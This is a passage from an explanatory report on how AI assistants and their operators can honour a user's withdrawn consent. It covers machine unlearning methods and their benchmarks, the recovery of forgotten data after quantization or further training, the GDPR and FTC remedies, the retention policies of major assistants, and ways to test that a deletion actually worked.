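Exact unlearning produces a model that could just as well have come from training without Ana's data. This is the counterfactual standard with ε and δ both set to 0, applied to the weights instead of the agent's behavior. The simplest way to meet this standard is to remove her chats from the training file and retrain the model from scratch.

Retraining a large model for every request would cost far too much, but an operator could collect requests and retrain once for all of them. If the operator regularly replaces its models, it could leave Ana's chats out of the next one, and their influence would end when it stopped using the old model. This works only if the new model isn't built from the old weights or trained on the old model's answers.

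Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

1. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and puts each example in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models never exchange updates.
3. It feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the weights before adding the next slice.
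4. When a question comes in, all the models answer, and the software combines their answers, for instance by majority vote.

To delete Ana's chat, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it, starting from the last copy saved before her slice.

With 20 equal shards, one request means retraining on at most 5% of the data. But suppose the operator collects 20 requests from people whose data are spread at random. Each request misses a given shard with a probability of 0.95, so the expected number of affected shards is

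20(1 − 0.95^20) ≈ 12.8

The operator would have to retrain about 13 of its 20 models. If it handled each request as it arrived, it would retrain a model 20 times. Without slicing, that is roughly as much work as training everything again. If it collected 60 requests before retraining, they would affect about 19 shards. This fits Bourtoule and colleagues' finding that sharding stops saving time at around three requests per shard.

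In 2019 tests with 20 shards, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of pictures, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other pictures removed most of that loss.

More recent tests on small models show the same trade-offs. In *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* (2026), raising the number of shards from 5 to 200 cut the time to retrain one forest-classification model from 3.4 seconds to 0.03, while accuracy fell only from 72.0% to 70.6%. Repeated requests are a bigger problem. In *IDSISA* (2026), SISA took 147 minutes on a small image model for one request and 927 minutes for ten that arrived one at a time.

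A language model needs an enormous amount of text to become fluent, so a model trained on a twentieth of it would probably be much worse. The operator would also have to run 20 models to produce each word. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that designs like SISA are rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training software and much more storage.

Another exact method suits ordinary language models better, but the operator has to prepare for it before training. In the method from Abdullah X's *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), the operator logs which examples the model reads, their order, and the random numbers and settings at each step, and occasionally saves a copy of the weights. To delete a chat, the operator returns to the last copy saved before the model read it and repeats the rest of the training with a blank in the chat's place.

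X tested this by training existing models a little further, each on a single graphics processor. After 5% of the records were deleted, replaying the training of a model with 2.8 billion weights produced exactly the same weights as a reference run that had also skipped those records. The replay took 52 minutes, compared with 53 for the original run, because one of the deleted records came almost at the beginning and nearly everything after it had to run again.

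That will usually happen with scattered requests. If m deleted records lie at random points in the training, the operator has to repeat, on average, a share of about

m / (m + 1)

or half the run for one record and 95% for 20. Deleting a block of records from late in one run required repeating only 41% of it. An operator that expects requests like Ana's could therefore train on users' chats last.

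### Approximate unlearning

Because exact methods are so expensive, most research on language models adjusts the existing weights and aims for a model that resembles the retrained one. Gradient ascent, one of the simplest methods, runs training in reverse on the text to be forgotten. Let p(y | x) be the probability that the model continues the text x with y. Ordinary training raises this probability, whereas gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

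L = average of log p(y | x) over the text to forget

If x is "Ana's neurologist treats her for" and y is "epilepsy", each step makes "epilepsy" a less likely continuation. However, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) point out in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that the formula has no stopping point. The logarithm keeps falling as the probability approaches zero, so the software can keep changing the weights until the model gets worse at everything else.

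Negative preference optimization (NPO), from 2024, weakens the push as the model forgets. It minimizes

L = average of −(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)])

Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start p equals p₀, and NPO's update is as strong as gradient ascent's. With β = 1, its strength falls to about 18% of the initial value once the continuation is a tenth as likely as at the start, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. Both methods usually add a second term that penalizes changes in the model's behavior on text it should keep.

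Operators still have to decide how long to run NPO, usually by saving several versions of the model and testing each. Di Gennaro and colleagues propose MASC, a method with a stopping rule. At each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text to be forgotten, MASC compares the original token with the model's most likely alternatives. It stops once the original token is no longer the most likely at enough positions. If a passage has 20 tokens and the original token has a probability of at most one half at 18 of them, the chance that the model reproduces the whole passage is at most 0.5^18, or about 1 in 262,000. This limit covers only the exact passage, so the model could still reveal Ana's diagnosis in other words.

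### How TOFU and MUSE measure forgetting

TOFU and MUSE, two widely used benchmarks for unlearning, both date from 2024. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Researchers train a model on all of them, use an unlearning method to remove a portion, such as a tenth, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. For each removed question, they calculate how probable the correct answer is relative to wrong ones under each model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then checks whether the two models' scores could plausibly come from the same distribution. A second score measures how well the model still answers questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the world.

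MUSE tests methods for removing text from a model, using BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can still reproduce the text word for word or answer questions about its content, and whether someone can still tell that the text was in the training data. It also tests whether the model remains useful, and whether the method still works for larger deletions and for several in a row.

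Many researchers have drawn stronger conclusions from these tests than their results support. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, found that several later papers ran TOFU without the retrained model and counted wrong answers as forgetting. MUSE itself treats less overlap with the original text as better, even though a retrained model would sometimes get part of an answer right. A model that refuses every question about Ana would do very well on such a measure, but a model that had never read her chats might answer some of those questions, and might even guess epilepsy if someone mentioned lamotrigine.

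Both benchmarks also test the removal of hundreds of passages that the model has clearly learned. Success on them is little evidence that a method can remove a single sentence the model read once, which may be harder to find and may also matter less.

### How forgotten content comes back

Operators often make a model smaller and cheaper to run by quantizing it before release, which means rounding each weight to one of a few levels (16 with 4 bits per weight). Research published in 2025 found that 4-bit rounding could restore much of the information that had apparently been removed from a model, and several groups confirmed and qualified this finding in 2026.

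Sadhu and colleagues explain that this happens because gradient-based methods spread the forgetting across billions of weights and change each one very little. In their tests, the typical changes were 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap between neighboring 4-bit levels, so most weights round to the same level as they would have before the forgetting.

The size of the effect varies greatly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on MUSE's news articles, unlearned models kept about 13% of the original model's knowledge on average, and 54% after 4-bit compression. Sadhu and colleagues saw accuracy on the forgotten questions recover by only a few percentage points.

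*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) tested eight existing removal methods on a model with 8 billion weights. After one of them, gradient ascent, the model correctly answered 2.8% of the TOFU questions it was meant to forget, but simulated 4-bit rounding raised this to 26.2%. The simulation applied to models that keep their training changes in a separate set of weights. When Khan and Sohel merged those changes into the main model and compressed it with ordinary 4-bit software, the answers did not return.

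They also conclude that 8-bit compression is harmless, but their own results make this doubtful. In the simulation, accuracy on the questions meant to be forgotten dropped to zero even when the model had forgotten very little beforehand, so the rounding probably damaged the models. With real 8-bit software, accuracy after gradient ascent rose from 7% to 11%.

A little further training can bring back even more. Khan and Sohel trained the gradient-ascent model for 50 steps on 200 unrelated examples, and its accuracy on the forgotten questions rose from 2.8% to 43.6%. An operator that removed Ana's data in June could therefore partly undo the removal with a routine update in July, even if the update used none of her data.

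Several 2026 methods try to prevent this, but all have limits:

- *Training with rounding errors.* Khan and Sohel make the model forget both at full precision and with simulated 4-bit rounding. At the settings that passed their test, accuracy on the forgotten questions stayed near 4%, but accuracy on the questions it should have kept was only 4.5%, against 52.1% after gradient ascent. A model this damaged has little left to recover.
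- *Protecting sensitive weights.* Wang and colleagues add rounding errors only to the weights where forgetting is most fragile, and update only the layers that matter most for it. In one 4-bit test on the news articles, this cut the score for remaining knowledge from 50.1 to 28.3. The score for knowledge worth keeping also fell, from 47.7 to 32.8.
- *Making larger edits in fewer places.* Sadhu and colleagues restrict the changes to the layers they traced and enlarge each one until it survives rounding. Their model forgot slightly more after compression and lost at most three points on a test of general knowledge. But they tested the method mainly on hazardous science, using 50 examples to find the layers, and an operator might have only one sentence from Ana.

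Tests of forgetting can become unreliable after compression or further training. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 measures of forgetting for models that handle both images and text. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was the best at detecting whether a model held the knowledge, but it did less well at staying reliable through such changes.

### What unlearning can and can't achieve

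*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that the word "unlearning" covers two different aims. Removal means that particular training data no longer affect the weights. Suppression means that the model stops producing certain content, through either further training or a filter on its answers. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the other.

If the operator suppresses Ana's diagnosis, it may remain in the weights and emerge in some other way. A filter may even have to store the diagnosis to recognize it. If the operator instead removes the diagnosis from the weights, the model may still be able to infer it. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's data but with data from many similar people. When a user supplies a few facts about that person, the model correctly infers their state of health.

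They give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed pictures, which can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because those pictures included people's own photographs from Disney parks. Deciding what to remove is also difficult. If Ana's colleague told the assistant about helping her through a seizure, that chat also contains Ana's diagnosis, but it belongs to the colleague's account.

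Yoon, Jun and No largely agree, and want researchers to reserve the word "unlearning" for removing a defined set of training data. Unlearning would succeed if the model couldn't be told apart from one retrained without that data. Researchers would use other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, for other methods. This would help Ana, because an operator that told her its model had "unlearned" her chats would be making a specific claim.

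Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They prefer a model that trained on someone's data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal private facts about that person to one that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. They point out that two models with very similar weights can behave differently, and that even a model retrained without the data may produce unwanted output. They also argue that operators can fake evidence of unlearning. Instead of comparing a model with a retrained one, they would set a statistical limit on how often it produces unwanted output.

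Such a limit would be easier for Ana to understand than a statement about weights. But the statistical method they favor assumes that future requests resemble the ones in the test. Somebody trying to find out about Ana's health will ask much more pointed questions than the average user, so a low average rate might hide a high rate for that person.

A guarantee about outputs also doesn't cover everything for which Ana withdrew consent. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the complaint is that someone used data without consent, suppressing the output may not be a relevant remedy, whereas a correct guess about the person based on other people's data may be acceptable. If Ana mainly fears that an employer will learn of her epilepsy, suppression may be enough, provided it still works after the next update. If she objects to the company using her chats at all, only removal addresses her objection.

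### Designs that keep a person's influence separate

The operator can avoid much of this by keeping Ana's data out of the shared weights. For personal fine-tuning, it can leave the main model unchanged and train a separate adapter for each user. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that adjusts the model's calculations. The software loads Ana's adapter only when she is using the assistant.

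Khan and Sohel's adapters for a model with 8 billion weights contained 13.6 million weights each, or about 27 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing one for each of a million users would take 27 terabytes, which a large company could afford. If Ana wants the assistant to stop using what it learned about her in this way, the operator deletes one file. The main model was not trained on her chats, so removal is exact unless the operator has merged the adapter into that model or trained another model on its answers.

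But Ana only wants it to forget her epilepsy, and her diagnosis is as hard to locate within the adapter as in any other weights. The operator would have to delete the adapter and train a new one on her remaining chats, which should be manageable. X needed 29 minutes on one graphics processor to train a model with a billion weights on five passes through TOFU's 4,000 questions and answers. A larger model would take longer, but Ana's chats probably contain less material worth learning. The operator could also train a separate adapter for medical appointments and load it only for those, which would enforce the purpose limit on her consent as well as her withdrawal. A text entry with a purpose attached does the same with less work, so adapters make most sense for habits and style, which are harder to write down.

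FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, applies the same idea to organizations. It is a mixture of experts, a model with several modules and a router that selects which of them process each word. Each organization takes a copy of a shared public model and trains its own module on its own data, without sharing the data. Because each module is trained to work with the same unchanged public model, the institute can combine the modules afterward without training them together. In the institute's tests of models with up to 37 billion weights, adding the modules improved average performance by 41% relative to the public model alone.

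If an organization withdraws, the institute removes its module and the other modules continue to work. But each module has billions of weights, so nobody could give every user their own. If an operator trained a single module on all its users' chats, it could honor Ana's request exactly only by dropping or retraining the whole module. That would still take less computation than retraining the entire model, and the operator could replace the module every few months to handle all the withdrawals since the last replacement together.

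The methods that work on weights already trained on personal data cost much more, or achieve less:

| Method | Test | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISA, in *IDSISA* | Small image model, ten separate requests | 927 minutes | Exact removal |
| Replay, in *Unlearning at Scale* | 2.8 billion weights, 5% of records deleted | 52 minutes | Exact removal |
| Gradient ascent, by Khan and Sohel | 8 billion weights, 400 answers to forget | 8 minutes | Many answers return after further training |
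| Forgetting with rounding errors, by Khan and Sohel | Same as above | 37 minutes | Answers stay forgotten, but so does most of the rest |

The times come from different models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They also come from small training runs, whereas replaying half the training of a leading model would take a large data center weeks.

### When the law treats a model as personal data

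If a model counts as personal data, the GDPR's right to erasure can apply to its weights. Regulators have disagreed about whether models count. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model stores no personal data, because it holds only fragments of words and the statistical relationships between them. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024.

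According to the opinion, regulators can't assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous and have to examine each case. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about the people in its training set is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary questions, on purpose or by accident. The assessment covers every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to provide information about a particular person, or to imitate that person's voice, isn't anonymous. An adapter trained on Ana's chats would therefore almost certainly be her personal data.

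A general model trained on her sentence once might well pass the test, and she would then have nothing to erase from it under the GDPR. If it failed, the operator would need a legal ground for keeping the information in the weights, just as it does for a database entry. The opinion doesn't cover how strictly the special rules for health data would apply. Under the opinion, if a developer has trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order the developer to erase part of the training data or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, all of the data or the model itself.

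Ana's case is less serious, because withdrawing consent doesn't make the earlier training unlawful. Bogen and colleagues think requiring an entire model to be erased because of one person's request would be an extreme reading of the right to erasure. In its 2025 guidance, the French regulator, CNIL, recommends testing whether a model reveals personal data under attack, and accepts that cost or practical difficulty may sometimes justify refusing a request that concerns the model. Operators will be able to rely on that exception more often the longer unlearning remains expensive, unless regulators expect them to choose designs that make removal easier.

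The United States has no general federal right to erasure, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to destroy models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built with data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition models and the images used to build them.

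The closest case to Ana's is the 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. Everalbum had promised to delete users' pictures if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them indefinitely. It had also used some users' pictures to develop face recognition. The FTC made the company delete the pictures and every model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos and videos. These orders punish a company for how it obtained or kept data, and Ana couldn't demand one herself. But an operator that promised to delete her chats, kept them and trained a model on them would take the same risk as Everalbum.

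## Dealing with copies outside the agent's memory

Even if the operator deletes everything the assistant can search and removes Ana's chats from its models, other copies of her diagnosis remain. Some are in the operator's backups and safety logs. Others belong to a calendar service, a booking website or the clinic, and the operator may be unable to delete those.

### Where the copies are and who can delete them

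The periods in this table come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's privacy notice of October 2026.

| Copy | Who can delete it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | The operator | When the backup expires. For saved files in ChatGPT's business workspaces, up to 30 days after deletion |
| Safety and abuse logs | The operator | Claude: up to two years for a chat flagged as breaking the rules |
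| Chats picked out for human review | The operator | Gemini: up to three years |
| Training sets | The operator | Claude: up to five years, if the user allowed training |
| Connected apps | Ana, or an agent that she allows to edit there | On the app's own schedule |
| Other companies' tools | The company that runs the tool | Under its own policy |
| Other agents | Whoever runs the other agent | No common deadline |
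| People who received a message | The recipient | When they choose, unless a law makes them keep or erase it |

Backups take time to clear because each one copies a whole system at one moment, and removing a single record is awkward. Operators usually wait for the backup to expire. If the operator restores a backup after a fault, Ana's diagnosis returns unless the operator has kept a list of deletions and reapplies it. Destroying an encryption key, as LinEra does, avoids this because the restored copy is unreadable.

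Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers. This makes it harder for a reviewer to learn who Ana is but, according to Google, it also means that deleting her activity doesn't delete the reviewed copy. European law largely excuses an organization from erasure requests if it can no longer tell whose data it holds, unless the person supplies details that identify them. But a chat that mentions epilepsy, a primary school and a particular clinic might identify Ana to anyone who knows her.

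Rating an answer can also create a copy that lasts longer. If a Gemini user has turned off the "Keep activity" setting, Google normally stores new chats for 72 hours. But if the user sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats and may keep them for three years. Anthropic keeps data attached to feedback for five years. If Ana taps thumbs-up because the assistant found her a good neurologist, she could preserve the conversation in which she named her condition.

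Many assistants also run on another company's model. If a small firm built Ana's assistant on Claude, Anthropic receives the text of her requests too. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes such text within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements and abuse, and that some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. For its most capable class of models, Mythos, Anthropic has required 30 days of storage on every platform since June 9, 2026. A firm that uses one of those models can't promise Ana that her requests will be deleted the same day.

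When an assistant is connected to other apps, the user has to delete shared data in both places. If Ana deletes her Gemini activity, the apps that received data from Gemini keep it, and if she disconnects an app, Gemini keeps what it already took from the app. OpenAI likewise warns that disconnecting an app does not delete chats that used its data. Even after Ana deletes an email, Gemini can keep using it for days. Gemini may also save sensitive information in files on a remote computer that it uses for longer tasks, and Ana would have to clear those files in a separate menu.

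Sharing makes copies even harder to retrieve. According to Google, if Ana deletes a Gemini chat she has shared, its public link remains until she deletes that too. If she types her diagnosis into a small web app that another user built in Gemini, only the app's creator can delete it. In July 2026, shared Claude chats appeared in Google Search, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork*. Removing a page from search results does not delete copies that readers have already saved.

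### What five assistants delete

The next table covers personal accounts. It is based on what OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta told their users between July and November 2026, except for the entry on deleting a Meta AI memory, which dates from March. The Copilot row describes the app that Microsoft released on August 18.

| Assistant | Deleting a memory | Deleting a chat | Periods and exceptions | Trains on chats by default? |
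|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Removes the entry. Logs of it may last 30 days, and the chat stays | Deletes it within 30 days. Saved memories and files stay | Longer for security, for legal duties, or if the chat no longer identifies the user | When "Improve the model for everyone" is on, as it was by default in 2025 |
| Gemini | Removes the entry. Gemini can use the chat until the user deletes it | Removes it from view, then from storage. Reviewed copies stay | Deletes chats after 18 months unless the user changes this. Reviewed copies last up to three years | Yes, for adults |
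| Claude | Removes the entry. The chat stays | Deletes it within 30 days. Saved memories stay | Up to five years for training, two years for flagged chats and seven for their safety scores | No, it asks first |
| Copilot | Removes the entry | Removes it from the chat history | No period given in the app's privacy guide | No, not for its foundation models |
| Meta AI | Removes the detail, but Meta AI may still mention it if the user discussed it recently | Removes it from the history. Public posts stay | No period given in the deletion instructions | Yes |

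In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting a memory doesn't delete the chat it came from, and deleting the chat doesn't delete the memory. This separation isn't technically necessary. In Claude's older memory system, which some business customers still use, a deleted chat drops out of the memory summary within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. The newer system gives Ana a clearer list of what Claude remembers, but keeps those entries after she deletes the chat they came from.

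Copilot for work accounts combines both approaches. Saved memories remain when a user deletes the chat they came from, but details that Copilot inferred from the chat history disappear within seven days of the user deleting every chat that mentioned them. Ana could therefore delete derived memories if she could find all the chats.

Claude has the control that comes closest to what she wants. If she had allowed it to remember sensitive topics, switching that permission off would remove every sensitive item from its memory. That would delete the epilepsy entry, but also anything it remembered about her religion or politics, and it would leave her chats in place.

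Switching memory off can mean several things. According to Microsoft, the new Copilot app stops saving memories but keeps the old ones until the user deletes them. In the previous version, Microsoft promised that Copilot would forget its memories when someone turned personalization off. For details drawn from past chats, Microsoft says deletion takes 30 days and is canceled if the user switches the feature back on during that time. The delay helps people who switched it off by accident. But if Ana turned the feature on again two weeks later because she missed its restaurant tips, she would also restore whatever Copilot had inferred about her health.

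Deleting an account removes more data than deleting a chat, but the exceptions still apply. OpenAI applies the same 30-day schedule and the same legal and security exceptions to both. Google keeps some records, such as how often someone uses Gemini, until they delete their Google account. Reviewed chats are no longer attached to any account, so deleting the account presumably doesn't delete them.

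The Washington Post found that Claude asks for permission before Anthropic trains on a user's chats, while Google trains on Gemini chats by default. If Ana deletes a chat or switches training off, Anthropic won't use the chat in future training, but it stays in any training run already under way and in finished models. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that Meta made a similar promise about deleted chats and offered an opt-out only in Brazil and Europe. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced training in the EU on data that included people's questions to Meta AI, but the right to object it described was for public data.

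A company that doesn't train on Ana's chats may still use them for something she never agreed to. Copilot can use chat history and saved memories to choose ads if ad personalization is on, and it may use chats to tailor what she sees on Bing and MSN. In some regions, Meta also uses AI chats to personalize content and ads. It passes messages to partner companies when its own AI can't answer, and *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) notes that Facebook's policy now allows it to share interactions with integrated partners. Google told users in October 2026 that it wasn't using Gemini chats to show them ads. Unwelcome ads based on a diagnosis may matter more to someone like Ana than a small change in a model's weights.

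### The court order that kept deleted chats

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons. In 2025 a court required OpenAI to do so for most people who used ChatGPT.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The newspaper and other publishers wanted chat logs as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work. They argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to set aside all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June.

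The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, but not Enterprise or Edu. It also covered developers who sent text to OpenAI's models without an agreement that OpenAI wouldn't store it. OpenAI kept the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It also told users that the order didn't change their training settings, so holding a chat for the court didn't make it available for training.

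In October, Judge Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new data, effective September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, as well as logs from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In a separate dispute over what the publishers could read, Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing details that identified the users. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

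If Ana had deleted her chat in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her account as usual, and her assistant couldn't have used it. But the text would still have been in storage months after the promised 30 days. OpenAI could have honored her withdrawal only in its mildest form, by not using the data for anything except the lawsuit. No product setting would have changed this. Customers were best protected if OpenAI had agreed to store nothing for them, because it then had no logs to preserve.

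### Letting the user hold the memory

Ana could instead keep the memory in a store she controls and let agents consult it when they need to. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab is developing the Human Context Protocol (HCP) for this purpose, as a common set of rules for connecting assistants such as ChatGPT to separate memory software. An HCP server offers an assistant three tools, which describe how the memory is organized, search the user's preferences and update them.

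The Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a meeting at Stanford in March, sets out a fuller design. Applied to Ana's booking, it would work like this:

1. The assistant asks her memory server for what it needs to book a neurologist, and presents a token that represents her permission.
2. A policy service checks whether the token covers that category of information and is still valid.
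3. A program called the context router selects the relevant entries and removes any details that the task doesn't require.
4. The server sends the result to the assistant and records which agent read what, and when.

When Ana withdraws her consent, the policy service rejects the token and the assistant's next request fails. She doesn't have to visit five companies' settings pages, and an agent she starts using next month can't read the diagnosis either. The log may be even more useful to her than the cut-off, because it shows which agents have already read the entry and therefore which companies she might need to contact.

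But ending an agent's access doesn't erase what it has already read. Once the diagnosis is in the model's context, the assistant's software may save it, summarize it or email it to someone. The company that supplies the model may also keep its own copy for 30 days. Ana's withdrawal of consent then depends on each of those companies deleting its copy, just as it would without a memory server.

The Global Memory Workshop's own examples have this problem. Alice, a pupil, lets a new mathematics service import part of her learning profile, and a boy's new clinic imports his vaccination record. If either family later ends the access, the service or clinic stops receiving updates but keeps what it imported. The workshop calls for trust to rest on rules that the system can enforce instead of "voluntary downstream compliance". Its design can enforce rules about reading the store, but not about copies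 made afterward, and the workshop lists how a withdrawal should spread between connected services as an open question.

Disclosing less to the assistant would help. For a request such as "find a neurology clinic with morning appointments," the memory server could run the search itself and return only a list of times. The assistant would never see the diagnosis, though it could guess it. The server would need a capable model of its own, and according to the workshop, most memory systems still send text to an outside company's model for tasks such as summarizing and filtering. The workshop's goal is to do this work on the user's own device with smaller models.

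HCP is also at an early stage. The Stanford lab aims to build a reference version of the server and try it on a handful of uses, and it refers to a paper with a working prototype. Earlier personal data stores, such as Solid's "pods", struggled because people had to host their own data and few services supported the stores. Large assistant companies also have a commercial reason to keep memories inside their own products, as the workshop acknowledges. So adoption seems a bigger obstacle than the design of the permissions.

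### Passing a withdrawal on to others

European law already requires an operator to tell recipients about an erasure where feasible. To do this, the operator only needs a record of what it sent to whom. Getting recipients to delete the information is harder, because it requires either technology that works without their cooperation or a way to oblige them to act.

Encryption comes closest to working without the recipient's cooperation. The operator sends an encrypted record, and the recipient's software has to request the key each time it opens the record. If Ana withdraws consent, the operator destroys the key. Ameur and colleagues' tests of LinEra support this approach, but only for records in one system. A clinic that received an encrypted note would copy the diagnosis into its own files on the first day, and destroying the key would not affect that copy.

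Another option is to attach conditions to the data, as Kaye and colleagues proposed for biobanks. A record might carry the rule "for medical appointments only, and delete if consent ends", along with an address where the recipient's software can check whether the consent is still valid. This suits exchanges between agents, which can read the rules without interrupting anyone. It only works if the recipient's software obeys the rules, so it could help an honest company avoid mistakes but wouldn't stop a dishonest one from ignoring them.

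The obligation to delete these copies comes from contracts. In a policy quoted by ConductAtlas, which compares companies' terms, the ride-hailing company Lyft promises to delete a person's information on request and to direct its service providers and contractors to do the same. This works best with companies that process data for the operator, because the operator can stop paying them. It gives Ana much less control over an independent business, such as an insurer, which may have its own legal reasons to keep her data.

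A signed certificate of deletion can be wrong for years before anyone outside finds out. In the best-known case, Facebook learned in 2015 that the developer of a personality quiz had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook demanded deletion and obtained written assurances from those involved, but in March 2018 journalists reported that copies still existed. One scandal doesn't show how often companies break such promises, and most have less to gain from keeping a stray diagnosis.

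California is now trying deletion requests on a much larger scale. Under its Delete Act, residents can send one request to every registered data broker through a state website, and since August 2026 brokers have had to check for new ones at least every 45 days. The system is too new to judge by its results. It also covers only companies that trade in data about people they don't deal with directly, so it wouldn't reach Ana's clinic or the apps she connected herself. The agent experiments that Ding and colleagues surveyed rarely trace a deletion even through the agent's own memory, let alone to another company.

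An operator could still do a lot with ordinary tools. Every time the assistant sends Ana's diagnosis somewhere, the operator could record the recipient, the purpose and a reference number. When she withdraws consent, it could delete the calendar event itself, instruct its suppliers to erase their copies, and show her the remaining recipients so she can choose which to contact. She probably wouldn't contact the clinic, since she still wants treatment and it has to keep medical records anyway.

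The wording of a deletion request can also disclose the information it is meant to remove. If an agent asks a hotel to "delete the fact that Ana has epilepsy," whoever opens the message learns about her epilepsy, perhaps for the first time. The agent can avoid repeating the diagnosis by writing "Please delete the note attached to booking 4471" instead.

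## Checking that a withdrawal was carried out

If Ana's assistant says it has forgotten her epilepsy, or can't answer a question about it, that is weak evidence of deletion. The model can't check the database, the backups or its own weights, and it would also fail to answer if the search missed a record that still existed.

Scoring errors can also hide disclosures. In one part of *AfterDeleteBench*, two models scored zero on questions about deleted secrets, although their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. The prompt had asked for the answer in one field, but the scoring program checked another. From the scores alone, the deletion appeared to have worked.

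### Comparing two matched agents

*AfterDeleteBench*, from October 2026, applies the counterfactual standard in an experiment. It uses 200 invented user profiles, each with a secret code. One agent received a message containing the code, and its software copied its stored messages into a summary and then deleted the original message. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message. Both then had to answer one direct question about the code.

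The first agent, running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, gave the exact code in 68% of cases, and in 64% on a second set of 200 profiles with unfamiliar vocabulary and types of code. The matched agent never gave the code in either set. Asking up to ten questions raised the first agent's rate only to about 74%, because when it gave the code, it nearly always did so on the first question.

In another test, the complete code appeared nowhere in memory, but its three parts (a region, a word and a number) remained in separate records, along with a rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62% to 99% of cases. When the number was missing, no model gave the full code, but 66% to 100% of replies still contained the region. Revealing part of a diagnosis can be as harmful as revealing all of it, so a test of Ana's assistant would also have to count partial answers such as "a neurological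 condition".

When the software deleted or rebuilt every summary that drew on the original message, the agents recovered nothing.

The matched agent matters even more for a fact like Ana's, which a model can guess. Suppose her assistant names epilepsy in 40 of 100 tests after the deletion, and a matched agent with the same lamotrigine reminder names it in 38. Nearly all the assistant's correct answers then probably come from her other records, so the operator would need to deal with those records instead of searching for a missed copy. *AfterDeleteBench* still counts every correct answer as a disclosure, which is sensible because an employer who read the answer would learn just as much.

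These results come from tests using random codes, small models released in 2024, and summaries that copied messages word for word. The zero after full deletion also depends on complete provenance records, so an operator without them can't expect the same result.

Testing can undo a deletion if the assistant saves the answer it recovers. After Qwen had recovered a code, a new session produced the code in all 76 cases when the software let Qwen save its answer, compared with 64 when it didn't. The other two models showed little or no such effect, but whoever tests Ana's assistant should still switch off saving first.

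### How much a score of zero proves

If an agent reveals a deleted fact with probability p, the chance of seeing no recovery in n independent trials is

(1 − p)^n

Two hundred failed attempts to recover withdrawn data, with no successes, rule out a recovery rate above about 1.5% at 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. An operator that handled a million withdrawals could pass this test and still leave data recoverable in up to 15,000 cases. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts with no recoveries.

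The trials also have to be independent. Two hundred questions to Ana's assistant aren't, because they all test the same deletion, and one summary that the software missed could affect every answer. Testing deletions for two hundred different people would show how reliable the operator's process is, but not whether it worked for Ana.

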